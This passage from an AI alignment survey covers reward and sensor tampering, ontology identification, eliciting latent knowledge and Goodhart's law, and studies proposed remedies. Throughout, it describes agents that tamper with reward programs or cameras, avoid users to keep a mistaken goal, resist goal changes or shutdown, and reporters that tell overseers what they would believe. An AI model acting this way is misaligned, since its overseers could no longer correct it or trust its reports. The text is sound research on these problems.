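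In the apricot room, the agent is meant to earn reward by acting on the apricot, which affects the picture and, through it, the reward. The agent could also tamper with the program that calculates the reward, which Everitt and colleagues call reward function tampering, or use the camera to tamper with the function's input.

They illustrate the first kind of tampering with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

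$$R_t = \theta_D \times \text{diamonds in the goal area} + \theta_R \times \text{rocks in the goal area}$$

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the correct settings are $\theta_D = 1$ and $\theta_R = -1$. The program initially rewards rocks, but visiting the user corrects this. The agent can also step on floor tiles that switch each setting between $-1$ and $1$.

| How the agent scores its plans | What it does in the grid |
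|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive | sets both values to 1 and collects everything |
| By the current reward function, allowing for how later changes would affect its own actions | avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks |
| By the current reward function, ignoring later changes | neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and gathers diamonds |
| By what the user really wants, with the user's correction as evidence | visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
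| By the reward function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds, and gathers them |

The second and third agents both use their current function, as Dewey's agents do. The second predicts that a corrected function would make it stop gathering rocks, so it protects the mistaken function. The third plans as if its current function would govern all its later actions, so it has no motive to prevent a correction. If a correction happens, it acts on the new function.

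These results assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This would fail if others could read the function and cooperate only with agents that had a certain kind of reward function. The results also assume that the function scores states of the world and not its own settings. For the second agent, they also assume that the function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might change the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

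The last two agents in the table can plan for a correction before it comes, but both have weaknesses. The one that learns directly what the user wants needs a rule for how the user's messages relate to the user's wishes. The designer has to supply this rule because the agent never observes the wishes and so cannot learn it within the model. With a bad rule, the agent may dismiss a valid correction. It may also go too far in seeking information, for example by forcefully interrogating the user. The last agent can learn the relationship it needs, but it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made if the agent had followed the safe policy.

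Everitt and colleagues illustrate input tampering with an agent that can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens. One remedy is a reward function that takes the whole history of actions and observations as input. If some fixed policy reliably achieves the goal, such a function can reward exactly that policy. In their grid, it would reward only moving one step up, one step right and then stopping. But anyone who could write such a function could usually program the behaviour directly.

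The other remedy, proposed by Hibbard, bases reward on the agent's beliefs. This works in the grid because the agent starts with a clear view and can later remove the pictures, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps a model trained to predict future observations. If no future observation could reveal the diamonds, representing them would not improve the model's predictions.

The reward function also has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, even as the model changes. Suppose one model records 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and a retrained model records the same belief as $(0.1, 0.9)$. An unchanged reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may have a motive to prevent changes to its model. This motive disappears if the agent ignores future changes, but the designer must then keep the reward function and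 the model matched.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based reward can be combined with the third agent's way of planning. Under their assumptions, an agent that combines them has no instrumental goal of tampering in either way, however capable it is. This is the strongest positive result in this group because it specifies which motives disappear and under what conditions. The result covers only the objective that the designer builds in. It does not show how to choose a good reward function, or whether a trained system would end up with the intended objective.

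### Reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) tries to keep the convenience of reward without making reward the agent's goal. In this setup, a true utility function $u^*$ assigns a value to each state $s$. The agent doesn't know $u^*$, but treats the reward as evidence about it.

That is not enough by itself, as the chess example shows. The agent can either bring about a neutral position, which is worth 0, or lose the game. It assigns a two-thirds probability to losing being worth $-1$ and a one-third probability to losing being worth $1$. Now suppose the agent considers losing on purpose and jamming its reward sensor at 1. If it takes the reading at face value, it concludes that losing is worth 1, so this plan has an expected value of 1.

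Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further restriction the agent is always equivalent to a reward-maximiser. After it receives reward $r$ in state $s$, it rules out every utility function that does not assign $r$ to $s$, so its expected utility is always $r$.

The restriction compares two predictions of the reward. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the sensor will show $r$ in state $s$, taking into account the condition of the sensor. $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability that $s$ is really worth $r$, according to the agent's current beliefs about the goal. The agent may take only actions that lead to states where the two agree. If it loses and jams the sensor, $B$ gives a reward of 1 with certainty while $C$ gives it a probability of one third, so that plan is ruled out. For the remaining actions, Everitt and Hutter prove that the value becomes

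$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_u C(u)\, u(s)$$

The reward no longer appears in the formula. Losing is now worth $\frac{2}{3}(-1) + \frac{1}{3}(1) = -\frac{1}{3}$, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge, where deciding to look should not change anyone's expectation of finding milk, but seeing milk should.

The designer does not have to list which actions count as tampering, but must supply beliefs about the goal that make the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is working properly. How to do this reliably is an open question. The theorem also covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It shows that the agent has no incentive to tamper, but some tampering is still possible, since a sensor stuck at 0 would pass the test in a position worth 0.

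### Rewards the agent never perceives

An agent with a goal about the world may never find out whether it succeeded. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy gives the example of Alice in Dominica, who donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa and usually never sees the result. Kosoy asks when an agent can learn to pursue this kind of reward.

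In general, a reward-maximising agent cannot be aligned by specifying a goal about the actual world. Suppose that two states look identical, only one is valuable, and the agent doesn't know which of its actions leads to which. If no experiment distinguishes the states, the agent cannot learn which action to take, however much experience it has. Replacing the hidden reward with the agent's own estimate of it, much as Hibbard's formula does, keeps the expected utility of every policy the same. But it conceals the failure to learn, because an ideal agent that knew the true environment would then be judged as though it didn't.

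Kosoy's solution defines states by their observable consequences. Each such state, called an instrumental state, specifies the probability of everything the agent might observe under every course of action it might take. Two situations count as different only if some experiment could distinguish them. The reward must be a continuous function of this state, and a fifty-fifty mixture of two states must get the average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that for any such reward, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of it.

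Running the experiment may reduce the reward. In one example, an agent uses levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. Opening a shutter to look inside makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips, so the agent has to keep the shutter closed most of the time. Kosoy also proves a bound on regret, the shortfall compared with an agent that knew the true environment from the start. The method alternates between acting on a plausible hypothesis and running experiments to measure the reward. The proof covers a simplified setting in which the agent sees the state but not its reward, and it assumes that the agent cannot make irreversible mistakes.

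The apricot goal fits Kosoy's definition if some test, such as cutting the fruit open, would expose a wax copy. The agent gains nothing from a fake that a test would expose, even if it never runs the test. But the agent would still succeed if it were permanently inside a delusion box that no experiment could distinguish from a room with an apricot.

### The apricot example again

In the earlier example with one cycle remaining, AIXI pressed the button because it was 80% sure that the button was the source of reward, while placing an apricot succeeded only half the time. This version adds a third option, holding a photograph to the lens, which fools the camera and the person watching 99% of the time. The table shows the expected value of each action for three goals.

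| Action | Goal: reward | Goal: the apricot on the plate | Goal: the apricot in the camera image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a real apricot | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Press the button | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold a photograph to the lens | 0.79 | 0 | 0.99 |

If the agent's utility depends on the apricot itself, tampering gains it nothing, whichever hypothesis about the reward is true. The agent also has no reason to run the experiment that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne described. Suppose 100 steps remain and honest work keeps an apricot on the plate 95% of the time. Working throughout has an expected utility of 95. Spending one step on tampering lowers this to 94.05 under either hypothesis, because whatever the agent learns about its reward would not change its plan.

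If the model identifies "apricot" by the camera image, the agent again has a motive to fool the camera, and would hold up the photograph. Its utility function can still have exactly the form that Hibbard proposed, because the image is also part of the world. If the examples used to specify the goal all came from an accurate camera, the apricot and its image would match the specification equally well. An agent that was unsure which one the goal meant, and weighted the two by probability, would hold up the photograph once it gave the image a probability above about 51%.

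Everitt and Hutter split the state into the condition of the sensor and everything else, and prove that an agent has no direct incentive to delude itself if its utility ignores the condition of the sensor. But a utility function over states could instead equal whatever the sensor reports, and an agent with that function would tamper with the sensor just as a reward-maximiser does. Such a function is hard to rule out for an agent that learns its goal from reward, because it agrees with every reward the agent receives, accurate or not. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the agent might initially assign such functions too little probability for them to affect its choices.

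Demski describes a version of the problem that better training examples cannot fix. A system learns a model of the world and then learns from labelled examples which modelled situations count as building a bridge. If someone plays it a video of bridge-building, it can recognise that no bridge is going up. But the concept "situations that people labelled as bridge-building" fits the examples at least as well as the concept "building a bridge". No further example can separate the two, because people would have to label it both positive and negative. Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds in which nobody labels anything. That would require the system to explain its model in terms people understand, which is also a difficult problem.

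### Motives that remain

Even an agent that pursues the real apricot can gain from more resources. Suppose a million steps remain and a guard would raise the chance of an apricot being on the plate from 95% to 99% at each step. The agent would benefit from building the guard even if this took 40,000 steps during which the plate stood empty. Its goal, like a reward-maximiser's, takes no account of the materials it uses. Hibbard expects that agents with model-based utility functions may seek to observe more of their environment, and that agents may also modify themselves to gain computing power.

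The agent can also gain by resisting correction. Suppose the designers decide they would prefer a peach and try to change the goal when 100 steps remain. The agent's current utility function assigns a value of 0 to a future with peaches. If the agent can block the change by giving up ten steps of work, it still expects $90 \times 0.95 = 85.5$ from the remaining 90 steps. Hibbard proved that an agent will not change its own utility function, and the same reasoning gives it a motive to stop anyone else from changing it, as with the agent in the grid that avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks.

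Everitt and colleagues' third agent has no motive to protect its reward function, but this comes from how it plans, and a designer could make an agent with an observation-based goal plan the same way. The result also doesn't cover the agent's motive to gain resources, and Everitt and colleagues leave side effects to future work.

Shutdown causes a further difficulty in Kosoy's framework. If an agent receives only one fixed signal after it is switched off, the framework treats every situation after that as the same state, with the same reward. An apricot that remains on the plate after shutdown therefore adds no reward. Unless the fixed reward is high, the agent has a reason to stay on. Kosoy proposes combining the framework with an external advisor who must approve irreversible actions. If the advisor's choices were consistent with a goal that favours shutdown, the agent would help with its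 own shutdown. Kosoy thinks it is plausible that such an agent can be proved to learn, but has left the proof to future work.

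## Describing the goal inside a learned model of the world

An agent that scores its plans by whether an apricot is on the plate needs some part of its world model to represent the apricot. A designer who wrote the model would know which part that is, but a capable agent learns its own model, which may describe the room in terms that no person chose. Researchers call the set of things and properties that a model uses its ontology, and finding the apricot in it is a case of ontology identification. Hibbard's model-based utility functions work only if someone has solved this problem for the goal in question.

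### The diamond maximiser

The standard example, from Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015), is the task of specifying an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given practically unlimited computing power. Diamond has an exact definition (carbon atoms, each with bonds to four other carbon atoms), so the meaning of the goal is clear. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why the task is still hard. The designers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, because quarks may be made of something physicists have not found. Even if the designers did know, they might not know how the agent's model represents it.

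The second kind of ignorance alone prevents a designer from giving AIXI a goal about diamonds. The designer can interpret the output of each program that AIXI considers, because it has the same format as the webcam's signal, but there is no general rule for working out the number of diamonds from a program's inner workings. Arbital gives the extreme example of a program that simulates another universe, in which a civilisation has evolved and works out what the webcam will show. To count the real diamonds, a utility function would have to find that civilisation, decode its thoughts and locate a concept that resembles diamond. Even then, the count would be available only if the civilisation had already estimated how much diamond there was.

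Cole Wyeth argued in 2026 that even full access to AIXI's hypotheses would not let us read them reliably, because of Rice's theorem. The theorem covers questions about what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs a 1. No procedure can answer such a question correctly for all programs, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Wyeth also pointed out that different programs can make exactly the same predictions, and that no procedure can check in general whether two programs do. Suppose one program simulates a world with diamonds and another makes the same predictions without simulating any. No observation could favour either program, so the number of diamonds the agent expected would depend on which program was shorter.

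Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but it doesn't rule out reading a particular program, or all the programs in a restricted class. For example, Arbital considers an agent whose hypotheses all describe the world as atoms. Its designers know the physics of about 1900 and nothing about the nucleus. In the agent's model, a carbon atom is an object of type 6 with a list of its neighbours, so a short program can count the diamonds in any possible future.

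This agent goes wrong when it encounters evidence of nuclear physics. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would still want diamonds. The agent can't do this, because all its hypotheses describe worlds made of indivisible atoms. The simplest one that fits the evidence is that an enormous computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling the webcam. The agent would then try to increase the number of diamonds in the world that contains the computer, and it is unclear how it would behave in ours. In effect, its designers gave it a goal about diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms, which don't exist.

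Arbital calls the missing step utility rebinding, which means changing the utility function so that it still refers to diamonds after such a discovery. The entry has no formula for this. Rebinding also involves choices that the old goal left open. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some parts of a human mind but not others. The agent could ask its programmers, but "programmer" is a term from the old model and may need rebinding too.

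This problem could arise long before an agent revised its model of physics. A realistic model would have several levels, and would represent an aeroplane's wings without listing their atoms. If the agent found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, a utility function defined in terms of the old representation would stop working.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

An agent has an ontological crisis when it adopts a new model in which its goal is no longer well defined. The term comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). AIXI never has one, because its utility depends only on its percepts, which keep the same format whatever it believes. But de Blanc found this solution unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment.

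The alternative is to build a dictionary between the two models. Each model has a finite list of hidden states, together with the probability that each action leads from one state to another and the probability of each percept in each state. The dictionary $\phi$ translates every state $j$ of the new model into probabilities $\phi_{ij}$ over the states $i$ of the old one. If $U$ is the old utility function, the new one is

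$$U'(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\, U(i)$$

To find $\phi$, de Blanc adds a second dictionary, $\psi$, from the old model to the new, and looks for the pair that lets each model imitate the other most closely. If one translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, the answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The two models should also agree about percepts. In slightly tidied notation, the search minimises

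$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi)$$

The matrix $T^x$ contains the probabilities of moving between states after action $x$, and $A$ contains the probabilities of the percepts. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one. $D(P \,\|\, Q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly $Q$ approximates $P$.

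The test case was an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found several solutions, of which this was the best:

| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
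|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old square 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old square 2** | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old square 3** | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| **Old square 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The translated utility is 1 at the right-hand end of the new corridor and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand on the third square, the same dictionary would give full value to the new fourth square and about half value to the new middle square, which is less obviously right.

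The method shows that a goal can be carried over to a new model without anyone rewriting it. But de Blanc described it as ad hoc, and the search is impractical for large models. It also uses only the models' structure, not the names of their states. If the old model contained a real apricot and a wax one that behaved alike in every respect the model recorded, a dictionary that swapped them would score as well as one that didn't.

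### Values about things that may not exist

In the corridor, the goal had a clear meaning at first because a programmer wrote the first model. But a goal of giving people what they want starts out in human minds. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that people's values are a function of latent variables in their own models of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. These variables may not match anything in the agent's model. For example, someone might value the happiness of ghosts, and want the ghosts to actually be happy, whatever anyone believes. If there are no ghosts, it is hard to say what an AI trying to help this person should do.

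People seem to value how things really are, since they want their friends to be happy and not merely to look happy. But the objects of their values don't seem to be complete physical states, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. It is hard to see how both can be true. An AI that evaluated its plans using a person's model of the world would inherit that model's errors. If it used a better model, the things the person valued might not appear in it.

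Wentworth traces several familiar failures back to this. If an AI asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures, few of the pictures would reveal a genocide in a distant country, so the AI might conclude that people only mind genocide when it appears in the news. It could ask them to rank its actions instead, but people can't predict everything that an action will lead to, and some actions don't fit their models of the world (someone from a premodern society would have had no way to think about genetic engineering). Observing what people do can also miss some of what they value, such as the welfare of a stranger whom none of their choices will ever affect.

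The ghost example is extreme. Losing one concept need not affect the others. A person who stops believing in ghosts, for example, still wants to protect their family. Wentworth also thinks that some latent variables do correspond to structures in the world. The pattern people call a tree recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells you something about others, so even an alien with a very different model would have reason to recognise the pattern.

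### Writing the goal by hand

A designer who wants an agent to have a goal about trees or paperclips still has to state that goal. Millidge argues against doing this by hand, and begins by trying to write a utility function for an agent that maximises the number of paperclips in the reachable universe. The function needs an input, and Millidge considers two kinds.

If the utility function takes the agent's observations as input, the designer has to know in advance what a universe full of paperclips would look like. The agent would also lose utility whenever it looked away, so it would spend its time looking at paperclips instead of making more. Any change to its sensors could break the utility function.

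If the function that defines the goal takes the agent's estimate of the state of the world as its input, paperclips that are out of sight still count. But the designer has to know, before the agent has learned anything, how a machine more intelligent than any person will represent paperclips. The agent may also change its representation later, and the function would not change with it.

Millidge concedes that this does not prove the task impossible. Board games are an exception, because their rules fix both the possible states and what counts as winning. For most other goals, Millidge expects developers to train the utility function on examples. They could then correct it by adding more. A utility function learned by the same kind of network as the world model might generalise to new situations about as well as the world model does, although the agent's planner would tend to select plans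 that the function overrated.

A commenter on Arbital's entry made a similar point about diamonds. The commenter thought the example made the problem look stranger than it is, because with diamonds designers are tempted to write out a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it. The commenter argued that an agent that had learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same process to identify programmers under a new physical theory. The commenter agreed that getting agents to care about things in the real world was a problem, but thought this was a strange way to approach it.

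### Teaching by example

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, examines whether examples can specify the goal. Its illustration is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A trained predictor uses the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video people would approve of. Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

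But to predict correctly what the camera will show after someone tampers with it, a predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Developers could therefore add a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They would train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it would also answer truthfully in harder ones.

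Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The direct translator translates the predictor's model into the human one. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator checks the points inside the vault for the diamond. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the actions alone.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
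|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A robber takes it in full view of the camera | "No" | "No" |
| A robber takes it after clumsy tampering that people notice | "No" | "No" |
| The system swaps it for a fake that no person could detect | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the first three situations can appear in the training data, because people would give the wrong answer in the fourth. Both reporters therefore fit the data perfectly. But if people make mistakes in the first three, the human simulator fits better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

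Suppose the agent's goal is for the reporter's output to be that an apricot is on the plate. This goal is about the world if the reporter is a direct translator, but if the reporter is a human simulator, the goal is about what a person would conclude from the camera, so the agent would hold the photograph up to the lens.

### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible case where it would fail. One coherent case, however unlikely, is enough to reject the method.

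The builder first tries to get better data. People could operate the vault themselves, try to fool other people, and then label the results, since they would know what they had done. The reporter would then have to do better than a typical observer, but it could do so by drawing the best conclusions possible within the human model of the world. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but this might take far more computation than training the predictor did. For instance, learning to predict how proteins fold might take much less computation than learning to explain why as well.

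The builder's last idea about data is to search directly for the changes to people's model that would most improve their predictions. People would then reason with the improved model. But the best model might not contain anything called "diamond" or "robber", and then people could not use it to label anything except the observations. The problem is now one of ontology identification.

The other approach is to leave the data alone and penalise features that the human simulator would be likely to have.

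| What training penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is large enough, the dictionary is even more complex |
| Computation | The translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made | Simulating a person may be cheap for the questions in the training data |
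| Relying on things the predictor works out late | The predictor works out the theft before the final video | It may work out what people will believe before it works out the truth |
| Working with many different predictors | A dictionary fits only one predictor | A simulator could recognise its own predictor and answer nonsense for any other |

In the third failure, a robber rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter under pressure to answer early could immediately say "yes" when asked whether the diamond is safe.

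A related proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the predictor's internal state. But a human simulator could use that state as a source of randomness to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider compatible with the video.

These failures show that none of the methods is guaranteed to work, but not that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate directly, since the predictor has already modelled the situation. They were optimistic that another year of work would bring them much closer to solving the problem or understanding why it was difficult.

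### A theorem about feedback

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the clearest formal account of why this is hard. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the answer the agent considers most probable. An evaluator rewards the agent whenever its answer matches the evaluator's own best guess. An agent is robustly capable if it does as well as possible by this standard in every situation under consideration.

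One of their examples is an agent that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. It could learn to predict whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. The two differ only for code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about such cases:

- If the engineer makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, every robustly capable agent ends up predicting the engineer's labels.
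- If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that predicts the labels. This holds for any training method that has no preference among agents that are robustly capable on the training situations.

The second result follows because the two agents are equally good in every training situation, so a method that uses only behaviour has no basis for choosing between them, even with perfect feedback.

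The theorem establishes what training may produce, but not how often. Real training methods may also violate its indifference assumption, since they can favour some networks over others that behave identically on the training data. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the engineer's question has a definite meaning for the agent. The difficulty would therefore remain even if ontology identification were solved. Without shared variables, it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

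One way around the theorem is to look inside the network. In *Returning to ARC*, the Alignment Research Center's executive director describes its agenda as finding mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do and using them to detect and address misalignment. The center has developed methods that estimate a network's average output from its structure and can compete with running the network on many sample inputs. It has also launched a public contest to improve these estimates for networks with random weights. Such networks have not learned anything, so this work is still far from finding how a trained predictor represents a diamond.

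Others are still trying to get better results from training. The method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on examples with different levels of oversight. The aim is for the model to later answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking.

### Natural latents

People share concepts in practice, despite the difficulties in theory. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings almost completely before they heard it. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and different networks seem to develop similar ones. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that would guarantee that one agent's concepts can be translated into another's.

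Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know $\Lambda$, neither part tells you anything more about the other, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
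- Redundancy: either part is enough to work out $\Lambda$ by itself, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container nearly meets both conditions. You can measure it accurately in any small region, and once you know it, the exact positions of the molecules in one region give you almost no information about the positions in a distant one.

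Wentworth and Lorell prove that if $\Lambda$ is natural, it is a function of any latent variable Bob uses that also satisfies mediation. This is because anything $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common has to pass through Bob's variable, and $\Lambda$ is something they have in common.

They also prove the converse, that a latent variable satisfying mediation comes with this guarantee only if it is natural. Bob could simply use $X_1$ as his latent variable, because once you know $X_1$, there is nothing more to learn about it from $X_2$. For the guarantee to hold, Alice must then be able to compute $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone. By the same reasoning, she must be able to compute it from $X_2$ alone, and together these two conditions give redundancy.

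The results are robust to small departures from the conditions. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. If every bias was equally likely initially, someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about her note (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the note.

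For the apricot, the two parts could be the halves of the fruit. Either half is enough to tell an apricot from a wax copy, so "apricot" satisfies redundancy. It doesn't satisfy mediation, because the halves also have their ripeness in common. But the argument about Bob's variable only requires Alice's variable to satisfy redundancy. If the agent's latent variables account for everything the halves have in common, then whether the object is an apricot or a wax copy must be a function of those variables.

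This is the most precise answer so far to the pointers problem, because it gives conditions under which a human concept must have a counterpart in another model. However, the two agents have to agree on how to divide up what they observe and on their predictions about it. Natural latents don't always exist, and the interesting ones are usually approximate. Some things people value, such as another person's private feelings, may not show up reliably in two separate parts of the world.

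The theorem also proves that a function exists but doesn't show how to find it or how complicated it is. If the function is very complicated, a penalty on complexity fails to rule out the human simulator. Wentworth and Lorell say agents would still have to do the hard work of figuring out which words refer to which natural latents, and they describe their conditions as a first step.

### Selecting a concept that the system has already learned

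Developers might not need to define the apricot if the system already has the concept. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designs that resemble the brain, described such a plan in 2023. Developers would let a system learn a good model of the world, show it a phrase such as "human flourishing", and note which internal pattern became active. They would then adjust the part of the system that evaluates plans so that it gave this pattern a high value. Seth Herd developed the general idea in 2024 and applied it to agents built on language models, which can receive their goal as a written instruction.

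This approach avoids Millidge's objection because people can look up how the system represents the concept after it has learned it, rather than having to predict the representation in advance. Evidence that networks develop many of the same concepts as people also supports this approach. However, Christiano and colleagues noted that large language models contain many structures and computations that people don't recognise, and thought models might become harder to understand as they surpassed human abilities.

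The main objection is that developers may select the wrong concept without noticing. A pattern that becomes active when the system reads "apricot on a plate" could represent the fruit, the words, or what people say about the scene. The same ambiguity arises with the two reporters, and examples from ordinary situations would not resolve it.

The concept may also change as the system learns. If the developers attached value to a particular pattern of activity, that pattern might come to mean something else. If they attached it to a phrase, the goal would depend on how the system later interpreted the phrase. The commenter on Arbital's entry would expect the interpretation to keep up with the system's other beliefs. That is plausible for apricots but less clear for "human flourishing", since new knowledge may leave several reasonable interpretations. Even if the system understood human flourishing,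 the concept might be a poor one to maximise.

Byrnes called the plan mediocre. Neither he nor Herd offers a guarantee like the one for natural latents, so the case for the idea depends mainly on experiments with trained systems.

### World models that people can read

Designers could also require the agent to build its model in a language they understand. Arbital calls this a transparent prior. The agent would still learn which model fits its observations, but every candidate model would describe the world in terms such as objects, categories and causes. Such a language can be rich enough to account for any computable sequence of observations, even though most programs would not count as explanations.

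The designers could then write a program that searched the model for whatever the goal refers to. To find carbon, it might look for things that bond with four others of the same kind, arranged in a tetrahedron. The agent would run the search again whenever the model changed. The program could also look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, which makes sense in a causal model but not in an arbitrary program. Arbital suggests that if the search found several candidates, the agent should ask its programmers which one they meant rather than pursue a mixture.

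A model can be hard to read even when it is written in a readable language. If the language suits the world badly, the best model in it may be a simulation of some other program, much as the atomic agent ended up believing in a giant computer. Arbital proposes starting with a toy problem in which an agent learns a simple causal model and pursues a goal about something several causal steps removed from its senses. Later versions would add discoveries that force the agent to change its model.

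David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more practical use of readable models in 2024. Their framework combines a mathematical model of the world in which an AI system will act, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system will meet the specification in that model. The specification refers to variables that people can inspect, so nobody has to search for the relevant concepts inside a neural network. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on this approach.

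The main objection is that someone has to produce a good enough model. Engineers have detailed models of some systems, such as electricity grids, but no one has a comparable model of a world that includes people and institutions. The proof also applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. If the model of the apricot room has no variable for wax fruit, a plan that puts a wax apricot on the plate could pass the check.

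## Choosing the quantity to maximise

Even if the agent's model contains the right concept and the agent pursues real apricots rather than pictures of them, the designer still has to choose which quantities it should pursue and how much of each. Once a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective; the rejections were real, but selectivity was only a proxy for quality.

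A small example shows how this happens without any tampering. A landowner has 100 hectares, of which $a$ are apricot orchard and $b$ are woodland, with $a + b = 100$. The land is worth $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ to the owner, so each extra hectare of either adds less value than the one before. The agent's goal is to maximise the area of orchard.

| Orchard (the agent's goal) | Woodland | True value |
|---|---|---|
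| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

If the agent starts with 10 hectares of orchard, the quantity it maximises and the true value both rise for the next 40. An owner who checked during this period would conclude that the goal was working. After that the true value falls, slowly at first. Felling the last hectare of woodland lowers it about twice as much as felling the 25 hectares after the halfway point. The agent finishes with a value of 10, the lowest possible for any division of the land.

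### What the goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, generalise this. In their model, a person values $L$ attributes of the world, and the agent's goal includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but physical limits force trade-offs. Their first theorem is that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the goal ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the agent could give up a little of it to get more of something in the goal.

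This may do little harm if the lowest level is tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the person's utility falls below any level $u$ one cares to name:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worth less than $u$. (Formally, the set of possible states worth at least $u$ is compact, for every $u$.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

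Under these conditions, it makes no difference which attributes the designer picked or how the agent optimises. The landowner's loss is limited because having no woodland is worth zero. If the land were worth $\ln a + \ln b$, the loss would grow without limit as the woodland shrank.

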